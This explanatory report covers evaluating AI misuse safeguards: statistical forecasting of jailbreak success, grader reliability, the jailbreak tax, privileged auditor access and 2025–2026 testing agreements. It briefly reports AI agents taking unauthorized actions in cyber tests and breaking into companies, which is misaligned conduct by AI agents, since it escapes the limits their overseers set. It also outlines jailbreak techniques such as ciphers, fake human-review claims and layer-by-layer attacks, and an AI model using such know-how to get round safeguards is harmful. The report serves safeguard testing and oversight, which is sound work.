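The fitted constants are a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. The match looks better than a real forecast would, because Hughes and colleagues estimated success at smaller budgets by resampling their complete runs, so the first two points already include data from later attempts. When they used only the first 1,000 attempts, their forecasts missed by an average of 4.6 percentage points across text, image and audio attacks. Forecasting is still good value for a tester, since 1,000 attempts per request cost $135 on this model and 10,000 cost $1,352.

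Later work explains the curve by differences between requests. Easy requests fall early, so success at large budgets depends on how many very hard ones remain. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success rates of individual requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. They then extrapolate from a small budget n to a large one N:

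1 − ASR(N) = (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

The larger α is, the faster success grows. Predictions of success at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per request, had an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A tester who compares attacks by a single attempt may therefore choose the one that is weaker over repeated attempts.

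Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is constant. In his model, which he tested on five small open models, the exponent slowly increases with the number of attempts. If he is right, a forecast with a fixed exponent will eventually underestimate the attacker.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast risk even when the initial test had produced no harmful answer. A query that the model refuses once might still draw a harmful answer once in 500 tries. They estimated this probability p for each query and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). The highest score expected among n queries rises roughly linearly with log n, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

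This method is hard for outsiders to use. Most of the experiments relied on token probabilities, which many closed models no longer return. A version that used only the answers took at least 100 samples for each of 10,000 queries. That is at least a million samples, more than AISI's whole search used. If a filter blocks every sample, all the estimates are zero and there is no line to extend.

All of these forecasts assume that the attacker keeps using the same method. Jones and colleagues assume attackers who don't adapt, and Biroli excludes attacks that use one result to plan the next attempt. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted values may change with the set of requests, and they fit each combination of attack, model and grader separately. Hughes and colleagues' own results show how wrong a forecast can be when the method changes. Their attack succeeded on 5% of requests to Gray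 Swan AI's Cygnet, and on 67% after they changed the instructions that accompanied the requests. A curve fitted to the first run would have described what more attempts of the same kind could achieve, but it would not have predicted the second result.

### Ruling out a bad test

Before treating a failed attack as evidence about the safeguard, a tester has to rule out problems with the test. Laboratory scientists do this with a positive control, a sample that should give a positive result if the test works. The cooking tester could run the same attack on an older assistant whose dessert filter is known to be breakable. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the new assistant is very little evidence that the new filter is strong.

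Researchers who study image classifiers have built controls to check whether an attack is strong enough for its failure to count as evidence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a "binarization test", which keeps the defended network's internal features but attaches a new two-way classifier. The test constructs this classifier around each picture so that at least one permitted change to the picture will cause a misclassification. An attack that can't find such a change is too weak to support a claim of robustness. The test also tries random changes, because the control is too easy if they can succeed.

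An outsider can't rebuild a closed classifier in this way, but can use an older product or an open pipeline, such as the one McKenzie and colleagues published, as a control. A very weak control shows only that the attack runs properly. Several controls of increasing difficulty would show roughly how strong a safeguard the attack can beat.

| Possible reason for the failure | Check |
|---|---|
| Weak attack | Run the same attack on systems known to be breakable |
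| Small budget | See how many attempts it needed on those systems, and whether success was still rising when the budget ran out |
| Early ban | Compare the number of queries sent before the account was restricted with the number needed on the controls |
| Poor surrogate | Test whether other attacks that beat the surrogate also beat the target |
| Faulty grading | Mix known successes into the answers, and have people regrade a sample of the failures |
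| Real robustness | After the other checks, have a separate team attack with different methods |

For attacks that use gradients, *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) offers more detailed checks. It describes six ways an attack can fail through its own faults and gives measurements of the search that detect them. Outsiders can't take these measurements on a closed product, but they can on the surrogate before using up queries on the target.

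No single check proves that a safeguard is robust. Robustness becomes a more likely explanation for failed attacks as testers rule out the other explanations and as teams with different methods fail independently. Ten teams that all use the same public toolkit provide much less evidence than ten teams with different methods.

### When the grader misses a success

Tests with thousands of answers usually rely on software to grade them, and the software can miss a successful attack. The grader's precision is the share of its reported successes that are real, and its recall is the share of real successes that it reports.

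*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared graders with human verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models used as graders had similar or better precision, 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65, so the worst missed 94% of the attacks that humans judged successful.

Low recall weakens the bound from zero successes. If the grader catches only a share r of real successes, the limit becomes approximately

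upper limit ≈ 3 / (n × r)

With 300 attempts and no reported successes, the upper limit on the attack's success rate is still about 1% for the trained classifier, but about 1.5% for a grader with a recall of 0.65 and 17% for one with a recall of 0.06. These figures assume that the grader does as well on the new answers as on the old ones. That may be optimistic, because adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer reversed the chat models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases.

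Agreement with another grader can hide the problem. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight graders the same four categories for sorting responses. One grader never used the compliance category in 900 responses, yet it agreed with the reference grader 78% of the time because most responses belonged in other categories. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often a grader uses each category, which takes no extra work and would have exposed this grader immediately.

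Which grader is better depends on what the tester wants to show. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes a method that accepts some missed jailbreaks in order to avoid false alarms. That suits a tester who wants to show that a safeguard is broken, but one who wants to show that it held needs high recall above all. *JailMeter* (2026) found that, on its own test set, the grader StrongREJECT had a recall of 26%, while JailbreakRadar had a recall of 99% but a precision of only 29%. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports both recall and the false positive rate, because false positives inflate the attack success rate.

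### When a success is worth little

A model can also comply and give a useless answer. Experts struggle to check instructions for a weapon safely, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers. They made models refuse ordinary mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions, broke the refusals with eight types of jailbreak, and checked the results. They define the jailbreak tax as

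tax = (accuracy without refusals − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without refusals

If a model normally gets 90% of its answers right and gets 45% right when jailbroken, the tax is 50%. The researchers count only the questions the jailbroken model answers, so refusals don't affect its accuracy. Some jailbreaks have almost no tax, while the worst had a tax of 92% in mathematics, even though it got past the refusals.

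Developers can't rely on this tax for protection, because it falls as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. The same Opus model lost just 2% under AISI's automated attack. The researchers advise against counting on degraded answers in a safety case. Their advice carries extra weight because all four work at Anthropic, which would benefit from the opposite result. However, the main tests were multiple-choice. A preliminary test on a longer task, using a version of Opus 4.6 trained not to refuse, found an average loss of 40%.

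For open-ended requests, graders can use a rubric, a checklist like those in Anthropic's and AISI's tests. A rubric for a cake recipe might give points for the quantities, the order of the steps, the oven temperature and the baking time. An answer that begins enthusiastically but gives no quantities would score badly, and a wrong temperature would earn no points. An expert still has to write the rubric, and a high score doesn't guarantee that a beginner could bake the cake.

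The tester should also apply the rubric to answers from the model without its safeguards and from a person with only a search engine, a comparison GAO's test lacked. Suppose the model scores 9 out of 10 without safeguards and 6 when jailbroken, while the person with a search engine scores 8. The safeguard has failed, because the jailbreak recovered two-thirds of what the model could provide, but the attacker would have done better with the search engine. If the person with the search engine had scored 2, the same jailbreak would have given the attacker a real advantage.

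A real success may also be hard to repeat. When Hughes and colleagues sent text prompts that had worked once again, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time on average. At that rate, five attempts would all fail about 17% of the time, and a developer who stopped there might wrongly dismiss a report of a successful attack.

### A claim that outsiders can test

Consider the statement "Our safeguards are robust against attempts to get help with biological weapons." No failed attack can prove it, and after a successful one the company can reply that it never meant experts, automated searches or last month's version. With invented figures, a testable version would read:

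> On June 1, 2026, the safeguards on our standard paid product would stop at least 70% of professional red-teamers from finding a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. Each tester may use any published method and has 40 hours, 5,000 queries and three accounts. A jailbreak counts if, on 15 of 20 unpublished questions, the answers it produces earn at least half the rubric score of the unguarded model's answers.

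The claim now defines success and sets limits on skill, time, queries, accounts, subject and date. If ten such testers work separately and all fail, the exact form of the earlier rule puts the share of similar testers who would succeed below 26%, which supports the 70% claim. Supporting a 90% claim would take 29 failures and no successes.

A single success would refute a claim that nobody could succeed within these limits, though no number of failures could prove it. The company's 70% claim allows some successes. If exactly 30% of such testers could succeed, six or more out of ten would do so less than 5% of the time, so six successes would be strong evidence against the claim.

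A bounded claim doesn't cover attackers outside the bounds. The 5,000 queries allowed here are less than 1% of the number AISI's search used against Constitutional Classifiers. The limits should therefore match the attackers the company is worried about. Clymer and colleagues, for example, base their safety case on novices. A developer following it would need a version of this claim about novices, including what they could do with a jailbreak someone else had published.

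## What does privileged access add, and what does it cost in independence?

A developer can lift many of the constraints on outside testing for testers it chooses. It can exempt their accounts from bans, show them a classifier's scores or give them access to a model without safeguards. These testers can learn far more than ordinary customers, but the developer can end their access and may have some control over what they publish.

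### The case for looking inside

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that sending inputs and reading outputs is not enough to audit an AI system properly. In their terms, grey-box access shows some of the system's inner workings, such as activations or token probabilities. White-box access adds the weights and gradients and lets the auditor train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers code, training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

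They argue that many black-box attacks use many queries only to estimate what a tester with the weights could calculate at once. The image attack that took 2.7 million queries without scores is an extreme case. They also argue that further training can bring out dangerous knowledge that a model normally refuses to share, and that a black-box tester can't study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system, which makes it hard to trace a failure to its cause.

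*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but also credits it with showing how the system behaves in practice, because the auditor uses the system itself. This matters for misuse. Criminals attack the same product that customers use, so a weakness that can be found only with access to the gradients may never help them.

### Does the argument hold when attackers lack the weights?

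Casper and colleagues argue that white-box audits find more problems in a system, even if outsiders will only ever have black-box access to it. The best reason to agree is that a defender needs to know the worst case. A tester with the weights can change a model's activations directly, which is called a latent space attack. Against the dessert filter, the tester would adjust the filter's internal numbers until it classified a cake recipe as bread, rather than search for words that disguise the recipe.

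Any text the filter reads produces some set of internal numbers. If the tester may choose from at least all the sets that a text could produce, then

success of the best text attack ≤ success of the best latent attack

If a thorough latent search fails, that is therefore good evidence that text attacks would fail too, including ones nobody has thought of. A successful latent attack is weaker evidence that a text attack would work, because there may be no text that produces the numbers it used.

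But having the weights doesn't guarantee a thorough search. When Hofer and colleagues attacked an open model, a method that used only the model's responses did better than GCG, which uses gradients. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box methods are competitive against language models. They recommend using both black-box and white-box methods, since each finds failures that the other would probably miss.

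Weights can also leak, which would give attackers white-box access too. But a thief who ran the model on their own computers would leave out the classifiers and the account monitoring, and could train away almost all of the model's refusals with a small number of harmful examples, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite. The risk of theft is therefore a poor reason to run gradient attacks on the classifiers, though it is a good reason to measure what the model can do after such training.

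For misuse safeguards, the most useful parts of the argument for privileged access are about separating the safeguard layers and knowing how the developer built them. A company can allow both without sharing the model's weights.

### What government testers received in 2025

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The table draws on their accounts, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Neither account mentions weights or gradients.

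| Kind of access | OpenAI, to AISI | Anthropic, to AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard prototypes | Yes | Yes |
| Models without guardrails | Versions with certain guardrails removed | A range from unprotected to fully protected |
| Internal policies | Guidance on biological misuse | Content rules, including specific prohibited requests |
| View of the monitoring | The written reasoning of the monitoring models | Classifier scores |
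| Other help | Some layers, and account bans, switched off | Design details and known weaknesses |

AISI's testing of OpenAI's biological safeguards began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds. Anthropic's testers found a universal jailbreak serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching that exploit.

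Neither company lists which access each discovery needed, so the last column below is a judgment from their descriptions.

| Flaw | Company | Could an outsider have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphers and swapped characters hid harmful requests | Anthropic | Probably, since such disguises need no inside knowledge |
| False claims of human review got past early classifiers | Anthropic | Possibly, but knowing the design would help |
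| Harmful text split into pieces to suit the specific defenses | Anthropic | Possibly, with much more effort |
| Content could enter or leave without triggering moderation | OpenAI | Probably, if the released product had the same settings |
| Universal jailbreaks beat the monitoring | OpenAI | Only with accounts that survived many flags |
| Two software flaws combined with an attack that hijacks the agent | OpenAI | Yes, with considerable skill |

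The last flaw, which CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, endangered the product's users and was unrelated to getting harmful help from a model. Early access helped CAISI understand the system, but it attacked the released version. CAISI first thought the two software flaws were useless to an attacker, then found a combination that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

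An outsider could therefore have found several of these flaws. Privileged access probably helped most with speed and with the attacks that took the most failed attempts to develop. OpenAI writes that malicious users without AISI's access and expertise would have had a much harder time finding some of the flaws.

Most of what the public knows about these tests comes from the two companies. UK AISI and NIST announced the work in general terms and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. AISI has since published more, including its automated attack on both companies' classifiers.

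### What each kind of access adds

Exempting testers from bans lets them finish a long search, but their work then can't show whether a ban would have stopped them. OpenAI reports that developing a universal attack set off many moderation flags toward the end of AISI's work, and concludes that a real attacker would probably have been banned. That may be right, but it is a prediction, because OpenAI had exempted AISI from bans. In GAO's covert test the following spring, the only suspension came after the investigators had finished.

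Classifier scores speed up the search and make failed attacks more informative. Suppose the dessert filter blocks anything above 0.50 and stops all of a tester's 300 attempts. A customer would see only 300 refusals, and the simple rule for zero successes would put the upper limit on the success rate at about 1%, whatever the scores were. A tester who sees the scores can also tell how close the attempts came to passing. If every attempt scored above 0.97, none came close. If twenty scored between 0.50 and 0.52, a slightly better attack would probably get through.

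Knowing which layer blocked an attempt lets the tester solve one problem at a time. Suppose a request has to pass an input filter, the model's refusal training and an output filter, and each lets through one attempt in ten, independently of the others. An attempt then gets past all three once in 1,000 tries:

expected attempts, all layers together = 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

expected attempts, one layer at a time = 10 + 10 + 10 = 30

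The saving is this large only if the tester can combine the three solutions without breaking any of them, which is often difficult. *STACK* used the same approach against an open pipeline. OpenAI let AISI use it too, by switching off some layers during testing.

When the version is fixed, a tester can rule out a changed product as the reason for a different result. Casper and colleagues call a system whose components keep changing a "black cloud", which is even harder to evaluate than a black box. AISI's work with OpenAI, however, aimed to improve the safeguards as quickly as possible, so its early results describe prototypes that OpenAI later changed. A developer that wants to both improve its safeguards and measure them could freeze the final version and have a new team attack it.

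Logs can show whether the system flagged a successful jailbreak, how long a reviewer took to look at it, and whether the provider connected several accounts to one person. An outsider can't observe any of this unless it ends in a ban. AISI could also read the monitoring model's written reasoning, which can show why the monitor let something through.

Testers can use a model without safeguards as a reference point for grading, and Anthropic says its unguarded versions let them score harmful answers precisely. These versions also let testers develop an attack with no defenses in place and then adapt it to increasingly strong ones.

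### The 2026 testing agreements

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover evaluations before and after release and allow testing in classified environments. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

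The announcement says little about safeguards. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so it can measure abilities such as hacking. These tests show what an attacker could gain by breaking a safeguard, but not how hard the safeguard is to break. Rozen and Godoy report in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests* that Google promised access to its "proprietary models" and data. Microsoft mentioned building shared datasets and workflows but didn't name any models, and xAI did not immediately respond.

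When access is voluntary, a company can also decline testing, even if it has allowed it before, for any reason or without giving one. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents in cyber tests, 17 of them by the previous Mythos model. AISI had enabled internet access and disabled the provider's cyber safeguards for those tests. Nothing public shows that AISI's findings caused the decision. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to selected US organizations at the time, but AISI had tested the previous model, which was under similar restrictions.

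### Who decides what the public learns

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. These "embedded evaluators" were to publish their main findings without company edits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

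Later in October, Anthropic announced three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Those at the highest level have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

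Only METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the highest level of access. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. They aren't allowed to see customer data, which may prevent them from checking how often real users get harmful help.

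The arrangements closest to misuse safeguards are less independent. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, but it is at the lowest level and needs approval to publish. A planned arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, includes adversarial testing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

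METR says in its *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for this work, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It has also criticized Anthropic, which had given it nonpublic material. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion" on automated AI research. The review didn't concern misuse, but Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access five months later, which is good evidence that an evaluator can publish criticism and still be given access again.

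OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo, where three of Casper's co-authors worked in 2024, has published the clearest terms. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask for removals just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

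These terms let readers see roughly where information is missing, which is much better than hiding the gaps. However, OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo can talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine isn't a neutral source, because its parent organization has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement includes the same restriction. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

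Access to staff also helps little if they are afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

An earlier investigation shows how much a company can influence a report without blocking it. METR and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Citing Reuters, RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed nonpublic data. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. Testers with excellent access may still miss things if they have very little time.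 These researchers spent six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### What the commitments and laws require

A report on training or company procedures can be valuable even if it doesn't show whether a safeguard resists attack. The table lists what the published commitments cover.

| Commitment | What it covers | Attacks on safeguards that customers face |
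|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks, incidents and practices | Not required |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | A chapter of a risk report | Not required |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and model behavior | Possible, but the details were still unsettled in October |
| OpenAI and its four evaluators | Initially, models during training and internal use | Not required |
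| White House Accord | Safety practices | Not required |

Evaluators have good reason to focus on internal use, because the most serious recent incidents began there. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, notes that Anthropic's models were running without the monitoring and classifiers of the public versions when they broke into three companies during tests. OpenAI's safeguards were also off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. However, this focus leaves testing the safeguards on public products largely to others.

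Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord in September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord's steps as voluntary. They include working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. RBC-Ukraine points out that the accord doesn't specify how to conduct the reviews. A company could therefore keep this promise by hiring an outside auditor only to read its policies.

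Audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 would help show whether safeguards are robust only if they required auditors to attack those safeguards. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its published safety plan without sending any adversarial prompts. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed a public registry of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. A registry could make it harder for dishonest auditors to find work, but it wouldn't give auditors access to the systems they need to test.

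The EU AI Act comes closer. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing, but they can do the testing themselves. The duty refers to the model, so it is less clear how far it covers separate filters and account monitoring. The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request API or source code access. Those powers could support an attack on a live safeguard, but the Act doesn't require one.

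OpenAI wants the US government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that no state can fully match the expertise, resources and access this takes, and that Congress should strengthen CAISI. Even if CAISI did the testing, a law would still have to specify whether it may choose its own targets and publish any failures it finds.

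### Testing without releasing the weights

Companies often cite the risk of leaks as a reason to limit access, but Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce it. An API could run an auditor's white-box tests on the developer's servers and return only the results. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock version of the model, somewhat like the open replicas discussed earlier, and then submit them to run on the real one. However, a very flexible API might return enough information for someone to reconstruct the weights.

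Auditors can instead work on site in a secure room. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Anthropic has compared METR to the inspectors that regulators place permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits METR's access better than its independence, because Anthropic invited METR, whereas a bank can't choose its inspectors or remove them.

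A neutral auditor needs both good security and protection from this dependence. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which shows that a small nonprofit can take secrecy seriously. But companies that choose their auditors can look for lenient ones. Casper and colleagues call this "opinion-shopping" and warn that it can gradually make audits less rigorous. Financial auditing has the same problem, which US law addresses with common standards and rules on conflicts of interest. For AI, a public body could assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a fee that every large developer owes, regardless of the results.

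Covert tests by public bodies are more independent than tests with privileged access, because the company can't choose the testers, prepare for them or edit the report. They also cover the company's use of bans. But the testers see no scores and don't know which layer stopped them, so they learn little from a failed attack.

The two approaches would work better together. One government team could use privileged access to develop an attack, and another could then try it on the live product from ordinary accounts, without telling the company when. The company would have to agree to this covert stage in advance, or the law would have to authorize it. The test would show whether the flaw exists in the product customers use, how many flags the attack draws and whether the company closes the accounts in time. The first team would have to keep the flaw from the company until the covert stage ended,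 because the company would otherwise fix it. For a serious flaw, the delay should be days rather than months.
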